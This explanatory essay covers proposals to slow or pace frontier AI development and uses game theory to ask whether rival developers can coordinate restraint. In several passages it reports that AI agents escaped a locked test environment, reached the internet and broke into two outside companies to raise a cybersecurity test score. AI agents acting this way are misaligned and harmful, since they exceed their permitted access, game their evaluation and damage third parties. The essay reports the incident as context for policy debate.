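# Whether AI Developers Can Stop Racing, and What Would Show That Attempts at Restraint Had Failed

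## Who has proposed slowing AI development, and what holds them back?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI models, the computer systems that now write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023 a growing number of people inside and outside those companies have proposed slowing or pausing this work. They worry that the models are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them. The heads of several developers now agree, but each would slow down only if rivals did, for fear of losing ground.

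The best-known developers are American. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) compete with them, and China has its own developers, including DeepSeek. People in the industry call these companies frontier labs because they work at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time.

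American AI companies compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States and China compete for economic and military strength. Congress could bind every American company with one law, but no authority stands above both Washington and Beijing. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining contest would be between him and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. He was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The contest with China is harder to resolve, partly because China is close. According to Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, but Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their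 models.

Proposals to slow AI development differ in how far they go. A pause stops increases in capability, though existing models may stay in use and safety research may continue. Pacing slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. De-escalation, the broadest term, covers any step by which rivals lower the speed or the stakes of a race, whether by agreement or by matching each other's moves. People who want pacing often reject a pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

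### From the open letter to the three-step plan

The first proposal to draw wide attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a narrower scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and a failed test triggers a pause. Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so developers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

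By January 2026 the heads of two leading developers were saying in public that they would like more time. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might help society to get the change right, but that it would take coordination. On another panel someone asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", as Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei did not go that far. He wished for Hassabis's longer timetable of five to ten years, and when the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. (Hashim also credits Amodei with the words "I would prefer that", said of a slower arrival. The World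 Economic Forum's transcript, which software generated, gives them to Hassabis.)

In the summer of 2026, some AI leaders moved from wishing for a slowdown to proposing ways to coordinate one. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would make a globally coordinated pause possible, the first frontier lab to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. This raised the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster with each generation. In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, Semafor reported, the labs could coordinate a slowdown. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked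 test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later, employees of the rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Roughly 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They wrote that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

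The request was more modest than some headlines suggested. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone else was doing the same. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it.

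Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 turned the general idea into a plan. He gave two reasons for writing it. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally badly behaved, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

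1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and at once.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support, since competition law may stand in the way.
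3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, so far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes versions of the third step that vary in difficulty. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left deterrence in place.

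The second step is also limited without the third. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. A lead of a few months would therefore allow a slowdown of only a few months.

Amodei's rivals responded to his essay the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, which was the most concrete promise any of the three made, though it concerns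 inspection rather than speed. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" means.

### The pressures against slowing

The most obvious pressure against slowing down is financial. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August 2026 while OpenAI's losses widened. This discourages restraint at both companies, since OpenAI needs a better model to catch up and Anthropic has a lead to protect. The wider economy also has a stake, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

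Share offerings add to the pressure against slowing down, because investors who buy at these prices are paying for growth. Musk's SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day, based on figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

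OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is weak evidence that it gave anything up for safety. Altman cited the work that safety required when he confirmed the decision in September, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). But three weeks earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held. By December the company was planning to list in the first half of 2027, and it had cut the sum it sought from private investors from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because their interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

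Fear of China holds back both companies and the government. The day after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later he called the whole matter a hoax.

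The Trump administration could act when it wanted to. In June it used export-control law to block two Anthropic models for some weeks, over fears that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. The same month, Trump signed an order that left government review of new models voluntary. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found no firm plans in a divided Congress either. So when the companies asked for help in September, the government was unwilling to give it, though the White House later backed embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry.

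### The case against slowing at all

Some critics think that developers should not slow down even if all of them could, partly because a slowdown would delay the good that AI might do. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delayed cures by a year, some people who fell ill that year would die of diseases that could have been cured. Amodei accepts the delay because he thinks that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Someone who thinks that chance is already near zero would conclude from the same reasoning that developers should not slow down.

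Others suspect the motive behind the proposal. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use rules to hold back newer rivals. The writer Dave Karpf shares some of this suspicion but wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning. An interested party can still be right about a danger, so this objection is mostly about who should write and check the rules.

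Sacks also wrote that if the unreleased models are frightening enough, companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The companies answer that if one of them slowed down alone, someone less careful would take the lead and the danger would be no smaller. That argument does not apply to steps that would barely set a company back against its rivals, such as admitting evaluators. Altman conceded this when he said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before addressing safety.

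Doubt about the danger also holds back a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considers the risks overblown, Garekar reports, though he too has a commercial interest, since his company sells chips to the developers who are racing. The worry is hard to dismiss altogether, because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked real companies without being told to. But nobody was hurt, and Amodei grants that the economic damage was minimal. His forecast about the internet is a judgement about what a stronger system would do, and the dispute is over how far a small incident supports predictions of a large one.

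### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Hashim and Axios describe the developers as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". The phrase comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each side, or player, gets a result that depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

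Suppose two shops on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first shop's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival closes | Rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First shop opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival closes, the first shop does better by opening (4 against 3), because it takes the rival's customers. If the rival opens, the first shop still does better by opening (2 against 1). The rival reasons the same way, so in equilibrium both open and get 2 each. Both owners would prefer a shared day off at 3 each, but neither can bring that about by closing alone.

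The result depends on the payoffs. If opening alone paid 2 instead of 4, perhaps because few people shop on Sundays, an owner whose rival stayed closed would want to stay closed too, so a shared day off would also be an equilibrium. Each owner would then need only enough confidence that the other would stay closed. AI developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing this second set of payoffs, while many commentators assume the first.

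Can developers and governments change the payoffs, or their confidence in one another, enough to make slowing down a best response? If the race continues, what evidence would show that they made a serious attempt and failed, rather than never seriously tried?

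## What kind of game are rival developers playing?

Both shops opened on Sundays because of the payoffs in their table. Rival AI developers face a similar choice between holding back and pressing on, but their race may end in a disaster that ruins both the winner and the loser. That risk can make stopping the sensible choice for both sides, or it can change nothing, depending on how likely the disaster is and how each side values victory, defeat and a pause.

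### Four games from one choice

Suppose two equally capable developers each decide, once, whether to race or to pause. Winning alone without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If both pause, they share the benefits of AI safely and get 0.5 each. If both race, the probability of disaster is p. Otherwise they tie and split the prize, so each can expect (1 − p)/2. If only one races, the probability of disaster is q. The developer that races can expect 1 − q, and the one that pauses can expect (1 − q)s, where s is the value of losing if there is no disaster. In each case below, p is larger than q, because two developers skimping on safety are more dangerous than one.

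If the danger is moderate and losing is worth nothing (p = 0.4, q = 0.2, s = 0), the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Developer races** | 0.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the shops. A developer does better by racing whether its rival holds back (0.8 against 0.5) or races (0.3 against 0), so both race and get 0.3.

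Now double the danger of a mutual race and triple that of a lone one (p = 0.8, q = 0.6, s = 0):

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.4 |
| **Developer races** | 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Racing against a paused rival now brings only 0.4, so a developer that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing (0.1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both race. With these numbers, pausing does better on average if the rival is more than 50% likely to pause.

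Losing need not be worthless. If one side's safe victory also brought the other cheap medicine and faster growth, s might be 0.6. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 the table becomes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.48, 0.8 |
| **Developer races** | 0.8, 0.48 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A developer now wants to race if its rival pauses and to pause if its rival races. If the rival is racing, the developer expects 0.48 from pausing, which is more than the 0.2 it expects from joining a very dangerous race. This is the game of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In equilibrium one developer races and the other pauses. But each wants to be the one that races, and if both do, they get the worst result in the table.

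Finally, keep s at 0.6 and return to the higher danger (p = 0.8, q = 0.6):

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.24, 0.4 |
| **Developer races** | 0.4, 0.24 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Pausing is now best whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this harmony, and it needs neither trust nor a treaty.

Two inequalities determine which of the four games the developers are playing. If its rival pauses, a developer does better by racing when 1 − q is more than 0.5, which means that q is below 0.5. If its rival races, the developer does better by racing when (1 − p)/2 is more than (1 − q)s.

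| | (1 − p)/2 > (1 − q)s | (1 − p)/2 < (1 − q)s |
|---|---|---|
| **q < 0.5** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **q > 0.5** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The threshold is 0.5 because a mutual pause is valued exactly halfway between victory and disaster. In general, racing alone becomes worse than a mutual pause once q, the chance of disaster, exceeds (victory − pause)/(victory − disaster). The threshold would fall to 0.1 if a mutual pause were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, or if the pause stayed at 0.5 and disaster were worth −4. Two people can therefore agree on the odds of disaster and still disagree about which game developers are playing.

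The value of losing, s, does not appear in that formula, but it affects how much trust a stag hunt requires. Suppose losing were worth −1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt above. A developer would then need to be 83% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself, up from 50%, so fear of losing can keep a race going even when both sides would rather stop.

### Who sees which game

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking in most economic and military work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives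 B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives, representing harm from accidents, misuse and war.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a stag hunt, which the researchers call a coordination game, if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for example, the game changes from one to the other at c = 1.6.

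The report's title is firmer than its finding. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate, but they put no figure on the prize or the damage, so they do not show that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They also treat c as the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Joining in after a rival has accelerated therefore adds no damage, and racing is always the best reply to racing. That is why they find chicken unrealistic. Chicken arises in the worked example because a second racer adds a lot of danger and losing is bearable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that extra danger from a second racer would change their game.

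Root (2026), another RAND researcher, found the same sensitivity in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons and the option of striking first made the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added dangers that threaten both countries.

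The best-known argument against the prisoner's dilemma borrows its premises from people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and draw out three dangers:

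- *War.* A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack before its completion.
- *Loss of control.* A system able to overpower every army could also overpower its makers. And it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave them little time to learn how to control it.
- *Concentrated power.* If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as well.

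A government that accepted all this would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This assumes their table lists the column player's payoff first, since the other order would make restraint best in every case.) With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

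This result depends largely on what Katzke and Futerman assume governments want. A government that cares only about survival loses little by giving up victory. It therefore values a mutual pause at close to 1 on the scale of the worked example, and a small chance of disaster deters it from racing alone. A government that wants to dominate would value the pause much less. Katzke and Futerman concede that even a government that cares only about survival may race if it cannot influence its rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then build, but an agreement that cut the 20% to less than 10% would reverse the decision.

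Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by changing one payoff at a time. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because a mutual race would raise several independent risks of catastrophe. They note that making AI do what its makers intend would remove only one of these risks and would do nothing about deliberate misuse or a preventive war. Finally, they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because coming first may not bring domination.

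At that point, they write, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because it only ties with restraint against a rival that holds back. But racing still scores higher than restraint against a rival that races (1 against 0), so a developer with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. Their argument therefore also depends on their claims that racing provokes rivals to race and that deterrence and agreements can discourage rivals from racing. They also suggest that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a race between both developers could be worse than losing, and restraint would be the better response even to a rival that races.

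### How bad must the danger be?

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and elsewhere have calculated where the boundaries between the possible games fall. They start from the premise that a nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy, whereas an out-of-control AI system also threatens its developer (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, *The Selfish Moratorium*). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe win the value 1 and a catastrophe −C, and assumes that a developer who wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In this model, pausing delays the contest for the sake of safety, but one side still wins in the end.

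For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest where a lead counts for a lot, the group's formulas imply that each should race, even if it trusts the other to pause, when C (how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is) is below about 1.6. Above that, a mutual pause is stable if each side trusts the other. Above about 8.9, each side should pause even if the other races. Doubling the model's uncertainty setting, which makes the result harder to predict from who is ahead, lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Many people would say that human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but a government that regards catastrophe as little worse than defeat would not.

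The model also allows for unequal rivals, and the outlook is worse in that case. If the leader would win 95% of the time at equal caution, it is willing to pause at any positive C, whatever its rival does. The laggard has so little chance of winning at equal caution that it keeps racing until C passes about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. It suggests that a comfortable lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the follower less so.

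A simpler version of the calculation appeared in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares how bad disaster would be with how good winning would be, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If the two are equal, a lone builder gains as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance must be below 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, below 1%. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so anyone who shares their estimate and thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad is in a stag hunt. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure the ratio, and a chief executive who hopes that superintelligence will save his own life might choose one much smaller than nine.

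Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that developers might race even if it is against their own interests, because people can play the wrong game. For example, champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares developers to cities that each drag a giant wooden horse through their gates for fear of being outdone, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. A developer may justify risks to other people by saying that it has no choice but to race. That defence requires incentives that really do favour racing, and the fact that everyone is racing does not show that such incentives exist.

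### Would winning be decisive, and losing ruinous?

Models of the race are often winner-take-all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the follower's expected market share is about zero, although a failure to align the leader's system would be disastrous for everyone. This assumption makes it attractive to race while others hold back and very bad to lose, which is a large part of the reason such models produce a prisoner's dilemma.

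Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader in an AI race could dominate its rivals. AI may improve in small steps, so that a country would need to be fifteen levels ahead to dominate, not one level ahead as advocates of racing imagine. A lead that large is hard to keep, because rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, steal it, or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories cannot produce quickly.

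The usual reply is that self-improving AI could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates the economic side of this and finds two patterns. In one, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. The second pattern can occur without self-improving AI, if a leader learns from its users and spends its profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot match. Leads have been small so far, but that is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does much of the work of building AI.

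If no one can win the race outright, the prize is smaller, which weakens the case for racing. But a rival also has less reason to start a preventive war, one of the main dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*, so that argument against racing is weaker too. Other dangers, such as losing control of a system or power slowly shifting to machines, depend less on whether anyone can win outright.

Whether losing is ruinous depends on who wins and on what terms. Governments could also deliberately raise the value of losing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, by making its own systems more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. This raises s in the worked example. It can turn a stag hunt into harmony, but it can also turn a prisoner's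 dilemma into chicken, which is an improvement only if at least one developer holds back.

Losing to another company hardly ruins a company. Its staff can find other jobs, and its customers may get a better product, which suggests that s should be high. But developers' fear of a less careful rival changes the payoffs they see. In the earlier game of chicken, a lone racer causes disaster with probability 0.2. If a developer accepts this figure for itself but puts its rival's at 0.7, pausing while the rival races is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to it, less than the 0.2 from joining the race. The developer now sees a prisoner's dilemma. If each developer thinks this of the other, both will race, even though at most one of them can be the more careful.

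### Why beliefs decide

A board or a government has to choose before it knows how the race will end, so it can act only on its estimates of p, q and s. If the true values make the game a stag hunt but both sides' estimates make it a prisoner's dilemma, both will race.

Disagreement alone can have the same effect. Suppose one developer accepts the high figures for danger (p = 0.8, q = 0.6) and its rival accepts the low ones (p = 0.4, q = 0.2), with losing worth nothing to either. The sceptic races whatever the other does. The worried developer knows this, so it races too, because racing is worth 0.1 to it and pausing is worth 0. It does so even though it thinks the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. A mutual pause can hold only if both developers take the danger seriously and each knows that the other does.

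They are some way from that. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Trump and the head of Nvidia are among the doubters. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Their model requires both the United States and China to be afraid, but the polls are of Americans and much of the other evidence comes from the United States and Britain, so it cannot establish what the Chinese leadership believes.

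Beliefs about winning matter as much as beliefs about danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a sudden advance in AI. Those who thought that AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response may then persuade the other side that it faces a race, even if the motive was defensive (political scientists call this the security dilemma). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warned of this risk, arguing that China was not yet racing for AGI and that American talk of a race might make it start.

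### What people do when disaster threatens

Experiments can show whether people stop when stopping is in their interest. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this on undergraduates, using climate change as the danger. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

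The incentive to pay differs greatly across the three versions. If everyone puts in €2 a round, each player goes home with €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps €40 only if disaster doesn't strike, which is worth €36 on average at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 90%, then, players would do much better on average by reaching the target together. Milinski said "all groups should have made it", but five of the ten failed. According to IPS, a news agency, players paid in at first, and then some stopped in the hope that others would make up the difference.

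Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when players are unsure where the danger begins. In such experiments, players spend their own money on imaginary emission cuts to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone loses heavily. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews the results. Groups usually avoid crossing the threshold when players know where it is. If they do not know, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain, although players still spend more on cuts than they would if there were no threshold. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do had no such effect.

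*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold creates a coordination game, and that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Milinski's game can illustrate why. Suppose that a group at 90% risk is €2 short of the known €120 target, and each player has about €20 left. A player who adds the missing €2 saves about €18 of their own money. Now suppose that the target could be anywhere between €90 and €150, with every amount equally likely. An extra €2 lowers the chance of missing it by only one in thirty. That is worth about 60 cents to the player who pays and €3.60 to the group, so each player wants someone else to pay.

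AI developers are worse off, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control. This uncertainty weakens the case for stopping, unlike uncertainty about who would win, which weakens the case for racing in the Leuven model. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which calls for a pause after a failed test, would give developers a threshold they could all see, whether or not it matched the real one.

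In the climate games, players who care more can pay extra to make up for those who pay nothing, but in an AI race no developer can offset a rival's uncontrolled system by being more careful itself. This difference should make free riding harder to tolerate in AI, and a single reckless developer more dangerous.

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, is much closer to the subject. Its players act as governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all working towards radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three experienced facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Companies generally raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Cooperation usually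 came only when governments imposed it, and deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down. Losers often used military force to stop a winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

The games also bear on the dispute about victory. Several teams often reached the goal at the same time, so those games had no single winner. The facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

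These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the game, and include no count of how often each thing happened. The designers built the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risk, and its rules partly determine whether teams finish together and how a losing team can respond. The findings are therefore not independent support for *The Manhattan Trap*, which cites the same games as evidence that losers would attack.

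Students and role-players can stand in for companies and states only to a limited extent. The students had real money at stake, but only €40, and Popular Science (2008) went much too far in reading their results as a fifty-fifty chance that humanity will cooperate on climate change. The experiments are better at showing whether a change in the rules makes people more or less cooperative, since the players were alike and only the rules differed. If cooperation collapses among students when the threshold becomes uncertain, that uncertainty probably discourages cooperation among executives too, though nobody can say how strongly.

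Role-players, by contrast, face a realistic situation, but they lose nothing if the world ends, and they bring their own opinions. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which is a reason to doubt anyone's portrayal of the Chinese leadership. Real leaders also have months to think and can talk to their rivals, and players cooperate more when they can communicate and watch one another. On the other hand, a student who paid into the fund did not have to justify the payment to shareholders or win the next election.

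## When do rivals who can watch each other stop in time?

Every month, a developer chooses again between racing and pausing, and it can often see some of what its rivals have done in the meantime. It can therefore slow down, watch, and speed up again if nobody follows, which it could not do in a one-off game. This may be enough to restrain a race, provided that rivals notice a change of pace soon enough to respond.

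### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

An early mathematical model of an AI race had discouraging results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams that each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

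For two bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a risky project wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader with a close rival takes risks too. But with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

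In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If luck matters more, public knowledge makes the race safer. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and rivals who are close gain little by neglecting safety.

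One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans might have built their missiles even if they had known this earlier, since they kept building after they learned they were ahead and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

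These models are about knowing a rival's strength before making a single decision. Knowing whether a rival is currently slowing down is different, because a developer can respond to that.

### The threat to race later

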